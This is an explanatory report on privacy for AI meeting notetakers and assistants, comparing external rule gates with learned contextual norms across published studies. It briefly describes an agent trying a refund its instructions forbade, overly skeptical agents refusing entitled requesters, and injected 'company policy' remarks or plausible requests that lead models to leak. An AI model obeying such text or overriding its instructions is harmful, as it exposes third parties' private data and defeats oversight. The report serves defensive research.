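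In the later versions of this logic, roles can change over time. At the Ontario hospital, a rule that checked the former physician's role on the day of the meeting would have kept his notetaker out, if someone had updated the staff list.

### Lessons from two privacy laws

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, translated the disclosure rules of two American laws into logic. HIPAA covers health information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) covers financial information. HIPAA forbids any disclosure that it does not list as permitted, while GLBA permits any that it does not forbid. Anyone who writes rules for a notetaker faces the same choice of default, which determines whether the notetaker may share information with a recipient the rules don't mention.

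The translation exposed a loophole in GLBA. If a bank gives customer data to an outside company, that company may pass the data to a second company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. But the clause does not limit where the second company sends the data next, because that company did not receive it from a bank. A notetaker's rules would have a similar gap if they blocked emails to Lena but let a colleague's assistant forward the notes to her.

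Software in 2010 also couldn't check many of the conditions. All but one of the clauses depended on what a message contained, and nearly all the HIPAA clauses involved someone's purpose or belief. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 GLBA clauses without anyone reviewing individual disclosures.

Datta and colleagues dealt with this by letting each condition be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks the conditions it can against the available records and returns the rest for a person to decide. With Ana's remark about Ben, for example, software could check who was on the mailing list, and the manager could then decide whether those people needed to know the diagnosis.

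Language models can now classify remarks, so they can evaluate many rule conditions that earlier software could not. But a rule applied this way is only as reliable as the model's classifications.

### A gate outside the model

In current designs, a planner or classifier, often a language model, fills in the parameters of a proposed flow, such as the recipient and the type of information. A gate, ordinary code outside the model, checks these parameters against the rules. Only permitted content reaches the recipient or the model that writes the answer.

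In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) required a structured description of each information flow before an assistant shared anything, but left the decision to a model. The assistants filled in web forms for fictional users. For each field, a supervisor model wrote an "information flow card", which listed features such as the sender, the recipient and the type of information, and then judged whether sharing was appropriate. A second model received only the approved fields and filled them in.

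Using people's judgments as the standard, the researchers measured what share of the necessary fields an assistant filled in correctly and what share of the inappropriate fields it filled in at all. Assistants that used the cards did better on both privacy and utility than those that censored themselves or made a yes-or-no decision.

A card makes a model's judgment easier to inspect, but the model could still judge the same card differently on another run. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) criticizes this kind of design because its enforcement is still probabilistic. It proposes a function that checks the sender, recipient, task and data labels at a point every transfer must pass through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also treats the agent as untrusted and places the rules outside it.

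*Ghost in the Context* (2026) sets out a design rule that a classifier may help find relevant policies but must not create authority. Text presented as a policy remains ordinary data. Under this rule, a participant could not change a notetaker's mailing list by saying "company policy is to send this to everyone."

Rules can also control the order in which an agent acts, for example by requiring it to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that checks each action before the agent takes it. If an action would break a rule, the system makes the model generate another action. In simulated retail and airline customer service, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks.

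A notetaker could use the same mechanism to require the host's approval before it sends anything. Rules about the conversation itself would be harder to enforce. The retail system could check a database to see who owned an order, but no database records whether a speaker meant a remark to be private.

### AskWearables

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) builds and tests a complete version of this design for fitness watches and similar devices. The system handles sensor records such as steps, sleep and heart rate, not speech.

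When an AI assistant asks a question, a planner model turns it into a structured query without seeing the user's records. The gate checks the query against a grant, which is the user's permission for one assistant to use certain measurements for one purpose, such as scheduling or sleep coaching. The grant also limits the period covered and the level of detail, which can be a yes-or-no flag, a comparison with the user's usual range, exact values, or raw data. Code then computes the answer and releases it at the lowest level of detail that answers the question, or at a lower level if the grant requires it. The assistant cannot gain access by stating a different purpose. The system logs every release and refusal.

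One test resembles the problem with Ben's diagnosis. A user asks a scheduling assistant to write to their manager and move a meeting, and to give the user's sleep data as the reason. The grant allows only a comparison, so the assistant can learn that the user slept less than usual but not how many hours they slept.

The researchers compared AskWearables with two common designs, one that puts the user's whole record in the prompt and one that gives the assistant unrestricted tools for fetching data. They tested nine models on 100 questions about ten fictional people. They also used questions from PHIA, a public benchmark on wearable data.

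| Measure | Whole record in prompt | Unrestricted tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 100 questions | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Privacy tests with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Correct on answerable PHIA questions | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| Declined PHIA questions that AskWearables does not support | 48% | 48% | 84% |

The gain in accuracy over the whole-record design is 14 points, but it falls to about 7 without two factors that inflate it. Some models ran out of output space when given the whole record, and one question matched AskWearables' own definition of a trend.

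The grants withheld every figure that counted as a leak, so AskWearables could leak only if a model made one up, which happened once in 300 runs. The test therefore shows that the gate enforced the grants, but not that users would choose sensible ones. The three frontier models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any design, so almost all of the privacy benefit went to weaker models.

The rules also made some answers worse. In 191 PHIA runs, the question was how many days met a condition, but the gate released only a yes or no. In another 108, the planner treated "heart rate" as a measurement outside the grant, although the benchmark term referred to resting heart rate, which the grant allowed. In both cases, the gate followed its rules, but the user did not get the right answer. In a test of six open-weight models, the revised system matched the whole-record design on new answerable questions,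 at 55%. It still trailed by 40% to 47% when the researchers scored it against PHIA's own reference answers.

Speech would probably be harder to handle than a heart rate reading, which arrives with a label and describes the person who granted access to it. Joel's remark about the price has no label, and Ben had no say in the rules for a call that discussed his illness.

### Rules for an ambient assistant

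Five rules seem simple enough to build into a notetaker. The drawbacks below are inferred from the workplace cases and the warehouse example, not measured.

| Rule | What the software must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing automatically | Whether the host has approved the notes | Notes arrive late or never |
| Admit no uninvited bot | Who is on the current guest list | The host has to admit people by hand, and may shut out a participant's captioning tool |
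| Stop when the host leaves | Who the host is and whether they are connected | A dropped connection ends the record of a meeting that continues |
| Stop when someone explicitly asks | Whether anyone has made a request | One person can end a record that others need |
| Never record certain types of meeting | What type of meeting this is | People lose useful records, such as evidence of what a manager said at a dismissal |

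A rule against sending notes automatically would probably have prevented the most harm. The investors and Waninger's managers could have removed the end of the transcript before it was sent. The rule would also have stopped the Ontario notetaker from emailing the hospital's list, but not from recording the meeting. But hosts may approve notes without reading them, much as some participants in the permission study by Malkin and colleagues agreed to requests out of habit.

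A rule against uninvited bots needs a careful definition of "uninvited". Checking for a valid link, for example, would have let the Ontario notetaker in. The rule also doesn't cover a botless notetaker, which doesn't join the meeting.

A notetaker that stops when the host leaves would still have recorded the private discussion if one of the investors was hosting, because that investor was still on the call. The notetaker could instead stop when any outside guest leaves, but the warehouse team would then have no record of anything after Lena's promise, including Tom's warning about the forklift checks. The guest rule keeps that record and only restricts who receives it.

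A request to stop should end the recording without deleting what came before. Otherwise Joel could erase the record of his suggestion to backdate the safety checks. A stop button would be more reliable than a spoken phrase.

An organization could write a rule against recording disciplinary meetings, legal advice or therapy sessions. The rule would need exceptions where the law requires a recording, and the assistant may not recognize a disciplinary meeting if its calendar title is something like "Catch-up".

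### Arguments for and against fixed rules

Fixed rules are predictable. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that decides who may retrieve an organization's documents. It checks the requester's role, their relationship to the person concerned and the document's label, but not the wording of the request, so rewording a request cannot gain access. Wording can more easily change what a model does. In one retail test, Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the account a customer demanded, even though its instructions forbade this.

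Rules also make errors easier to trace. If Lena received Joel's figures, the company could use a log to find the rule that allowed it and correct that rule. It is harder to tell why a model allowed a disclosure, or whether a new prompt would prevent the next mistake.

The main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every case. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, from PrivaCI, a research community that studies contextual integrity, uses the term "lacuna" for a flow that no norm covers, as distinct from one that breaches a norm. Fixed rules can also cover a case badly. Suppose Lena's connection drops for five minutes while the others discuss where to put her shelving. The guest rule would withhold that part of the notes, even though everyone would want her to have it.

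Rules can conflict as well. Letting prohibitions override permissions settles some conflicts, but not those between two duties. For example, a company might promise participants that it will delete a recording within a week when it already has to preserve its records for a lawsuit. Barth and colleagues defined an action as weakly compliant if it meets the rules' present requirements, and strongly compliant if some future course of events would satisfy all the rules. Starting the recording would be weakly but not strongly compliant, because no later action could fulfill both duties. Checking for strong compliance would reveal the conflict before recording began.

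A rule that users have to switch on also does nothing for people who never change the defaults. Otter's option to turn off automatic sharing, for example, did not help the investors. A manufacturer's default settings may therefore matter more than its options. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that participants at the 2026 symposium named default settings for AI agents as a subject for future research.

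### When the system misreads the meeting

The most serious weakness of fixed rules is that even a correct rule fails when the software applies it to the wrong facts. If Lena walked out of a conference room but left her laptop connected to the call, the log would show her as present, and the guest rule would let the notetaker send her Joel's offer. A rule against recording therapy would not help if the software mistook the session for an ordinary conversation.

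Thornton and colleagues tested this problem in a fictional clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gave 2,520 combinations of person and document. When the researchers labeled the documents themselves, the gate reproduced their policy exactly, as designed. When language models wrote the labels, the policy got worse in all seven configurations, which used six models.

The models assigned the right sensitivity category to between 78% and 86% of documents. They were much worse at listing the roles that should have access, and one configuration got the list right for only 23%. This is partly because a document does not state who may read it, so the models had to guess the clinic's policy.

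The models were also inconsistent. When they labeled the same documents five times with the same request, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. This finding holds even if the researchers' own labels were wrong. In a separate test on 214 flows from HIPAA court cases, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures.

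Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy and that software outside the model should enforce it. In the warehouse company, a manager could specify who may receive legal advice, so the model only has to recognize when Priya is giving it. This removes the guesswork about policy, but the model can still fail to recognize the advice. Speech probably adds more errors, since the software also has to transcribe the words and identify the speaker.

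These errors accumulate. Suppose a rule depends on who is on the call, who is speaking and whether the remark is legal advice. If the software gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time. Wording the rule more precisely would not raise that figure.

Rules that need few facts, or facts that software records directly, are therefore safer. A rule against sending anything automatically doesn't require the assistant to interpret the conversation. Under other rules, the assistant can withhold a remark when it is unsure, but this leaves gaps in the notes.

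People can also supply some of the facts. A host can choose a meeting's type in a few seconds when scheduling it, but nobody will label a thousand remarks by hand. If Mara marks the meeting as "planning" and Priya unexpectedly gives legal advice, the rule for legal meetings will not apply unless a classifier detects the advice or Priya asks to stop the recording.

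## Learning the norms from data and feedback

Nobody can write a rule for every remark in a meeting or label each one by hand. A model can instead learn norms from surveys of what people accept, from training that scores what it discloses, or from one user's choices and corrections. What it learns depends heavily on whom the researchers surveyed and how they scored its disclosures.

### Asking people what is acceptable

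Researchers often find out what norms people hold by describing information flows that differ in one or more parameters and asking participants how acceptable each one is. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) used such questions about education and turned the answers into privacy rules that software could check for consistency. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) applied a similar method to devices in the home.

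*Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,738 people, about half of whom used a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa. The survey covered 15 types of information, from weather updates to bank details, and 15 recipients. Ten of the recipients were people the user might know, such as a partner or neighbor, and five were organizations, such as advertising agencies and the makers of apps for the assistant. Some questions stated a purpose, and some added a condition, such as anonymity or a right to delete the data. Each participant rated 24 of the 120 scenarios, usually for several recipients or conditions at once.

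The recipient had the most influence on whether people accepted a flow. The second most influential factor was the type of information when the recipient was a person, and the purpose and conditions when it was an organization. Participants' age and general concern about data collection mattered less. Relevance to the task was also important. For example, participants tended to accept an email app receiving their email, but not a music app receiving it.

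The researchers then searched the answers for simple patterns that could serve as default settings. The table shows some of them.

| Proposed default | Answers that agreed |
|---|---|
| Allow sharing with a partner | 70.6% |
| Refuse sharing with visitors | 88.1% |
| Refuse sharing with close friends if there is no stated purpose | 69.3% |
| Refuse sharing voice recordings with people the user knows | 77.6% |
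| Refuse sharing with advertising agencies | 85.9% |
| Refuse sharing with apps unrelated to the information | 79.7% |

Even the best of these defaults is wrong for about one answer in eight, and the one for partners is wrong for nearly three in ten. Two of the defaults also conflict when a partner asks for a voice recording. Abdi and colleagues therefore proposed defaults only as a starting point, from which the assistant would learn each user's preferences over time. They doubted that people would adjust detailed settings themselves.

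These results support limiting who receives a notetaker's notes before worrying about individual topics. But in every scenario, the information was about the person speaking to the assistant. The researchers left information about several people for future work and did not study bystanders within range of the microphone, so we cannot tell from the survey what Ben would accept when Ana discusses his illness.

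### A survey in which the recipient did not matter

A later survey gave a different result. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States to each rate 30 scenarios in which someone received their chat history. The type of recipient (such as a hospital, an insurer or a technology company), the recipient's country, the purpose and the topic had no detectable effect on the ratings.

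The appropriateness ratings depended slightly on whether users knew about the collection, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. Collecting the data without telling users lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by about 2. Users rated being told about the collection almost the same as being asked for consent beforehand. The average rating was only 37.6, so most of the flows seemed inappropriate whatever the conditions.

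Differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement. Tran and colleagues combined the features at random, so a hospital might receive the chats to personalize advertising, and a recipient's role means little when the purpose doesn't fit it. Abdi and colleagues gave recipients more plausible purposes, such as a ride service that needs an address to send a driver. They also let participants compare recipients side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences.

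A model trained only on the ChatGPT survey might learn to ignore the recipient. That would be a problem in a notetaker, as the leak to Alex Bilzerian shows.

### Reasoning about a disclosure before making it

Surveys show which flows people accept, but a model also has to apply that knowledge while it writes. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) first tries to improve this with a prompt. Before answering, the model is told to describe the task and its setting, then decide whether sharing each personal detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate.

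The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The team used GPT-4 to write 729 practice tasks, such as sending an email to book an appointment. The tasks covered ten areas of life, including healthcare, work and friendship. They also covered three transmission principles: confidentiality, consent and sharing no more than the task needs. GPT-4 then marked which details each task required and which should be withheld, and selected keywords for both.

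A simple program scored each answer by searching it for those keywords:

reward = (share of required keywords present) − (share of restricted keywords present).

An answer that did not separate its reasoning from its final text scored −1. For each task, the model wrote a group of answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

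Suppose the task is to tell the team about Ben's shifts. The required keywords are "late shifts" and "next month", and the restricted ones are "kidney disease" and "treatment".

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "There is nothing to report." | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| "Ben has started treatment for kidney disease, so late shifts next month need cover." | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "Ben is having treatment, so late shifts next month need cover." | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
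| "Late shifts next month need cover." | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Saying nothing scores the same as revealing everything, so a model cannot do well by refusing to answer. But the third answer reveals that Ben is ill and still scores above the group's average of 0.375. Training on this group would make that answer more likely, although it would reinforce the fourth more strongly. Once the model usually wrote the fourth answer, the third would fall below average and training would make it less likely.

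The keyword search can also miss paraphrased disclosures. "Ben is on dialysis, so late shifts next month need cover" contains neither restricted keyword and would receive the full reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, Lan (2026) describes the reward as simple and easy to audit but coarse, and suggests training a separate model to score answers. Such a model could recognize a paraphrase.

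### Results on PrivacyLens

The researchers trained models on 590 of the tasks and then tested them on PrivacyLens, a message-writing benchmark with human annotations. The table is from *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, a summary by Microsoft, where some of the work took place. It gives the share of responses with a leak, followed by helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Original | With reasoning prompt | After training |
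|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% / 1.78 | 28.8% / 1.17 | 31.1% / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% / 1.99 | 44.8% / 2.13 | 33.7% / 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% / 1.05 | 21.3% / 1.29 | 18.5% / 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% / 2.37 | 42.8% / 2.27 | 33.9% / 2.30 |

The training cut leaks by about a third for three of the models without making them much less helpful. Mistral's results show why the reward counts required details as well as restricted ones. The prompt alone reduced Mistral's leaks slightly more than training did, but made its responses much less helpful. Training restored the helpfulness and kept most of the privacy gain.

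Llama's leak rate did not improve, but it had started low, partly because its responses were rarely helpful. Among the helpful ones, the leak rate fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

The improvement on PrivacyLens is encouraging because its cases are longer than the training tasks and involve detailed use of software tools. The model had therefore learned more than how to handle GPT-4's invented emails. But three of the four trained models still leaked in about a third of cases, which is far too often for an assistant that sends messages without review. All four are small and old, and the researchers did not train any model larger than 14 billion parameters. In larger models, the prompt reduced leaks from 30.4% to 23.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 29.0% to 19.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

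The meeting-summary task from ConfAIde is closer to what a notetaker does. Wizwand's *Privacy Reasoning on ConfAIde Tier 4* (2026), a page of benchmark results, reports that the trained Qwen2.5 7B leaked the secret in 30% of cases, down from 80%, and omitted public information in 15%, up from 10%. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests a small test.

A model's reasoning can also create a privacy risk. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) found that reasoning often contains sensitive user data, and that longer reasoning contains more of it even as the final answers become more cautious. An attacker can extract the reasoning, or the model can accidentally include parts of it in its answer. A notetaker that saved its reasoning could therefore store the same details it had decided not to share.

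### Learning one person's boundaries

A general norm may not suit a particular user. Some people in Ben's position would want the team to know about the illness, so that nobody thought they were avoiding late shifts. Several researchers have tried to predict these preferences.

General facts about a person are a poor guide to whether they would share their data. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine models the demographics (where available), AI experience and general privacy attitudes of 1,000 real survey participants, then asked the models to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of answers correctly; most questions had four or five possible answers. More reasoning and larger models barely improved accuracy. A person's stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who worry about privacy may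 still share a great deal.

Information about the person's actual boundaries seems more useful. *CIDER* (2026) compared boundaries that GPT-5.4 had worked out for individuals with boundaries based on groups or general norms. The individual boundaries matched or beat the group ones in 71.7% of cases and the norm-based ones in 83.0%. These figures include ties, so they overstate the advantage.

Models can also override what they know about a user. In some CIDER failures, a model applied a professional confidentiality rule even though the user had previously been willing to share general or anonymized information. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a model makes a disclosure that seems appropriate in the context even though the user has forbidden it. This error is more serious because the user has already made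 the decision. The researchers reduced both errors by altering the model's internal processing, which only a developer with access to the model itself can do.

These studies mostly concern preferences that people have already stated or shown. Learning from corrections to an assistant's work would be harder, because a correction doesn't show why it was made. If a manager deletes a line about Ben's shifts, the line might have been private, wrong or dull. An assistant that assumed it was private could start withholding schedules from people who need them. It could avoid this by asking the manager to choose a reason with one tap.

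An assistant should also be able to show what it has concluded from a user's earlier choices. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that putting a user's past decisions into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them, and makes its judgments hard to interpret. The paper's alternative relies on logical entailment, so a new decision must follow from earlier ones. A user could then check the steps, but in many new situations no decision will follow from the earlier ones.

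### A simulation of sharing and refusal

People often decide what to share during a conversation, after hearing the other person's reasons. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated this with two language models exchanging messages. One had private information, such as a bank account number, and the other tried to obtain it.

The researchers used four types of situation:

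- Nobody needs the information, and the person asking has no role that would entitle them to it.
- Nobody needs it here, but the person asking handles such information in another job.
- Someone really needs it, but the person asking is not the one entitled to receive it.
- Someone needs it, and the person asking is the right recipient.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles and no added personality, the holder never shared information in the first situation and always did in the last. The third situation caused the most trouble. In one scenario, a student was waiting for a refund and the billing office needed the student's bank details. When a fellow student asked for them instead, the holder sometimes shared them. This happened with all three wordings of the office's requirement. Holders played by three other models also disclosed information to the wrong person in such cases.

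A notetaker could make the same mistake. If human resources needs to know about Ben's treatment to arrange his shifts, a colleague could mention that need and ask the notetaker for the details. The request looks plausible because the need is real, but the colleague has no right to the details.

The researchers also gave some holders memories that made them trusting or skeptical. Trusting holders revealed information during activities that did not require it, while skeptical ones revealed less but sometimes refused people who were entitled to ask. A company that trained its assistant only to be more suspicious might therefore have fewer leaks but more missed deadlines and unpaid refunds.

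Each type of situation used different activities and roles, so the comparison does not isolate what caused the disclosures. In every case, the information was also about the person who held it. An assistant that holds other people's secrets has less reason to guard them unless someone trains it to.

Some recipients have interests opposed to the user's. For example, Lena would benefit from knowing how much Joel is willing to pay. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms do not capture the threat from an opponent who probes for information to use against the user, and it trains agents for such encounters. A company that expected its assistant to negotiate would need to test it against people trying to find out how much the user is willing to pay.

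### Preferences, laws and norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argued in *Position* that AI researchers apply contextual integrity inadequately. They reviewed nine works on language models, including ConfAIde, CI-Bench and the information flow cards of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. Seven described flows with all five parameters. But all nine substituted laws, people's preferences or something similar for norms, and none used the second step of Nissenbaum's test, which is to judge whether a flow that breaks a norm might still be justified. Taheri and colleagues summarize the complaint as being that researchers treat the theory like a checklist.

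The difference matters when a preference conflicts with a legitimate norm. For example, a model trained to match the preferences of patients who want secrecy would learn to withhold a doctor's report of an infectious disease. Laws are also imperfect substitutes for norms, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

The work by Lan and colleagues appeared after the critique, but much of the critique still applies to it. GPT-4 classified details as required or restricted, so the models learned norms from its classifications. In the dissertation, Lan replies that following the theory even partly can make assistants more trustworthy in practice. The fall in leaks on PrivacyLens supports this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss such work, but they want researchers to describe it as inspired by contextual integrity and to examine new flows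 with experts and the people affected.

A company can follow that advice without solving the whole theoretical problem. Before training a notetaker, it could have employees and managers discuss the cases they disagree on and apply Nissenbaum's second step to them. The model would then learn from decisions they had debated instead of an average of their first reactions.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that models' answers can change when someone rephrases a question or reorders the options. The answer to a single test question may therefore not reflect what a model has learned. They suggest asking each question in several ways and accepting an answer only if most versions produce it.

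### Resignation and differences between groups

Survey respondents might call a flow acceptable out of resignation, because they believe companies will take their data anyway. Behavior is also hard to interpret. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but 47% had used ChatGPT for health advice. Those who had might have been careless, or they might have needed the help and had no better option.

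That survey also gives some reason to trust questions about acceptability. Participants doubted that their chats would stay private but still rated most of the sharing as inappropriate, so they could evidently expect a practice without approving of it. Researchers should therefore ask whether a flow is acceptable, because asking what people expect would invite resigned answers.

*Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) studies what popular websites ask people to enter, instead of relying on hypothetical questions. This shows what is common in practice, but a company can ask for a phone number it does not need. Similarly, a model that learned norms from existing meeting recordings might classify recording everyone as normal.

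Averages also hide differences between groups. In the voice assistant survey, about 72% of participants were under 35, and older participants accepted fewer flows. Defaults based on the whole sample could therefore be too permissive for older people. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. If the tool kept no images and passed none on, 60% of respondents would rather have AI than a person read their sensitive documents. Among disabled respondents, the figure was only 17% if a technology company received the images.

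A developer could respond by training on answers from several groups and testing the model separately on each. But people in one meeting may belong to different groups, and an assistant should not guess someone's norms from age or disability. When the groups' norms differ widely, the more restrictive default is usually safer, because someone can still share a withheld fact later but cannot take back one that has already been shared.

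### Feedback from the wrong person

Usually only the user corrects an assistant, but a leak often harms someone else. Suppose Ben's manager finds the summaries too vague and repeatedly asks for more detail. The notetaker may learn to include reasons for absences. The manager would see this as an improvement, and Ben may never know that he could have objected.

More feedback from the same user would not solve this. An assistant could instead be stricter about requests to reveal more than about requests to withhold more. If a user asks it to withhold more about other people, it could comply immediately, unless someone else needs the information. If a user asks it to reveal more about a colleague, it could do so only where the colleague has agreed or the organization's rules allow it.

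The organization could also collect feedback from people who appear in the notes. It might send employees a short report of what the notetaker shared about them, with a way to object. This works less well for a barista who talks near someone's pendant, because the assistant has no way to contact her and should not try to identify her to ask.

### Learning from norms that recording has changed

Norms change, so a model trained on old data may enforce expectations that people have abandoned. Lan proposes regularly updating the lists of required and restricted information, but deciding which changes the model should follow is difficult.

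Suppose a company surveys its employees every year and retrains its notetaker on the answers. In the first year, most employees object to sharing transcripts with senior managers, but the company shares them anyway. By the third year, fewer object, because they have become used to the practice or have stopped saying anything important in meetings. The retrained model then classifies the flow as appropriate. The result resembles the context gaming that Apthorpe described, even though nobody manipulated the survey.

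Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that norms always change, and note that a contextual integrity analysis examines them at one moment. That moment should come before the new practice has had time to influence people's answers. The company could keep the first year's results and require an explanation before the model departs from them. It could also ask whether employees still tell their managers about illness or failing projects, which acceptability scores would not reveal.

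An assistant should learn some changes in norms. For example, colleagues who once disliked transcripts may come to rely on them, especially if they are deaf or often miss meetings. An assistant that always enforced the oldest norm would deny them those transcripts.

### Fixed rules and learned norms on the same cases

The table applies both approaches to earlier examples. Researchers have not tested either approach on these examples, so the entries are inferences from the studies and the workplace cases.

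| Case | Fixed rule | Learned norm |
|---|---|---|
| Joel discusses the price after Lena leaves the call | Keeps it from her if the call log is right | Probably withholds it, but may overlook that she is on the mailing list |
| Lena's connection drops while the others discuss her shelving | Withholds something she needs | Can recognize that the discussion concerns her delivery |
| Ana explains why Ben cannot work late shifts | Blocks the diagnosis if the software recognizes it, but may block the shifts too | Can mention the shifts alone, but sometimes reveals the reason |
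| A colleague claims to need Ben's medical details for human resources | Refuses if the staff directory is correct | May share them because the need is real |
| A participant says that company policy is to send the notes to everyone | Ignores the remark | May obey it |

Fixed rules work best when the decision depends on who someone is or whether they were present, while learned norms work best when it depends on what a remark means or how much of it the recipient needs. Each handles the other's cases poorly, which is a good reason to combine them.

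### Combining limits, judgment and questions

A combined assistant could prepare its notes in three steps:

1. Code outside the model removes anything that a fixed limit forbids for a particular recipient.
2. A trained model writes the notes from what is left. It may withhold more, but it cannot restore what the code removed.
3. If the model is unsure about an item, it leaves the item out and asks someone.

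For Ana's call, a fixed limit could keep health information from everyone except the manager. The model would then receive only the part about the shifts and could predict whether the team needs Ben's name or just the dates. If the prediction was uncertain, the assistant would ask the manager before adding the name.

An organization should reserve fixed limits for flows that could do serious and irreversible harm, such as sending a diagnosis to the whole team or legal advice to an opponent. Each limit should depend on few facts. If limits covered every minor preference, the model would have little left to decide and the notes would lose much of their value.

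No published test seems to cover all three steps together, but some evidence supports parts of the design. Models may disclose information that a user has told them not to share, and this finding supports enforcing the most serious limits outside the model. Lan's dissertation describes a related system that learns privacy rules from simulations and then enforces them through firewalls, which filter what reaches and leaves an assistant. *Loyal Agents* reports that this system reduced leaks and successful manipulation while maintaining the quality of the work.

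Microsoft's results for PrivacyChecker, which was also included in the MuPPET tests, give some evidence for combining judgment with written policy. PrivacyChecker has a model list the information flows in a task, judge each one, and apply optional guidelines such as "keep phone number private". Microsoft tested it with OpenAI's o3 model in live exchanges with real software tools. Compared with an ordinary privacy prompt, PrivacyChecker reduced the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools and from 28.6% to 16.7% with three.

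The model itself applies the guidelines in this system, so they are not strictly fixed rules. Microsoft also did not report how much of the improvement came from the guidelines and how much from the model's reasoning. A better test would give two groups of users the same trained model, add an external gate for one group, and measure both leaks and missing information in each. Lan lists this kind of comparison as future work.

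### How often an assistant can ask

Questions help only if people read them. Flemings and Annavaram describe privacy fatigue, in which people who feel overwhelmed make poor privacy decisions. The permission study by Malkin and colleagues showed signs of this. Researchers do not seem to have measured how many questions a day people will answer carefully.

The earlier formula for keeping a remark can show how much inattention matters. Here B is the benefit of sharing an appropriate item, H is the harm of sharing an inappropriate one, and p is the probability that the item is appropriate. If a fraction f of answers are approvals that nobody has thought about, and the rest are correct, the value of asking is

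pB − f(1 − p)H − c,

where c is the cost of the interruption.

If p is 0.8 and H is nine times B, the assistant should withhold the item if it cannot ask. If everyone reads the question, asking is worth 0.8B minus the interruption. If half the answers are unthinking approvals, asking is worth −0.1B before counting the interruption, so withholding is better. Without counting the interruption, asking breaks even with withholding when about 44% of answers are unthinking approvals.

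Participants in the permission study approved fewer than a quarter of the improper requests, so asking for permission would still be worthwhile in this example. But they used the assistant for one short session and knew that researchers were watching. Someone who has seen the same question every day for a year will probably be less careful.

If the assistant is unsure about 10% of the 48 judgments in the earlier mailing-list example, it will ask roughly five questions per meeting, or 24 a day for someone with five meetings. It could instead ask once about each uncertain item and list the proposed recipients together. A single review after the meeting would interrupt people less, although few participants in the permission study opened the review screen.

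The assistant should also ask the right person. The manager can say whether the team needs to know about the late shifts, but only Ben can agree to share his diagnosis more widely. Asking him may cause another leak by revealing that Ana told the manager about his illness. If so, the assistant should leave the diagnosis out without asking anyone.
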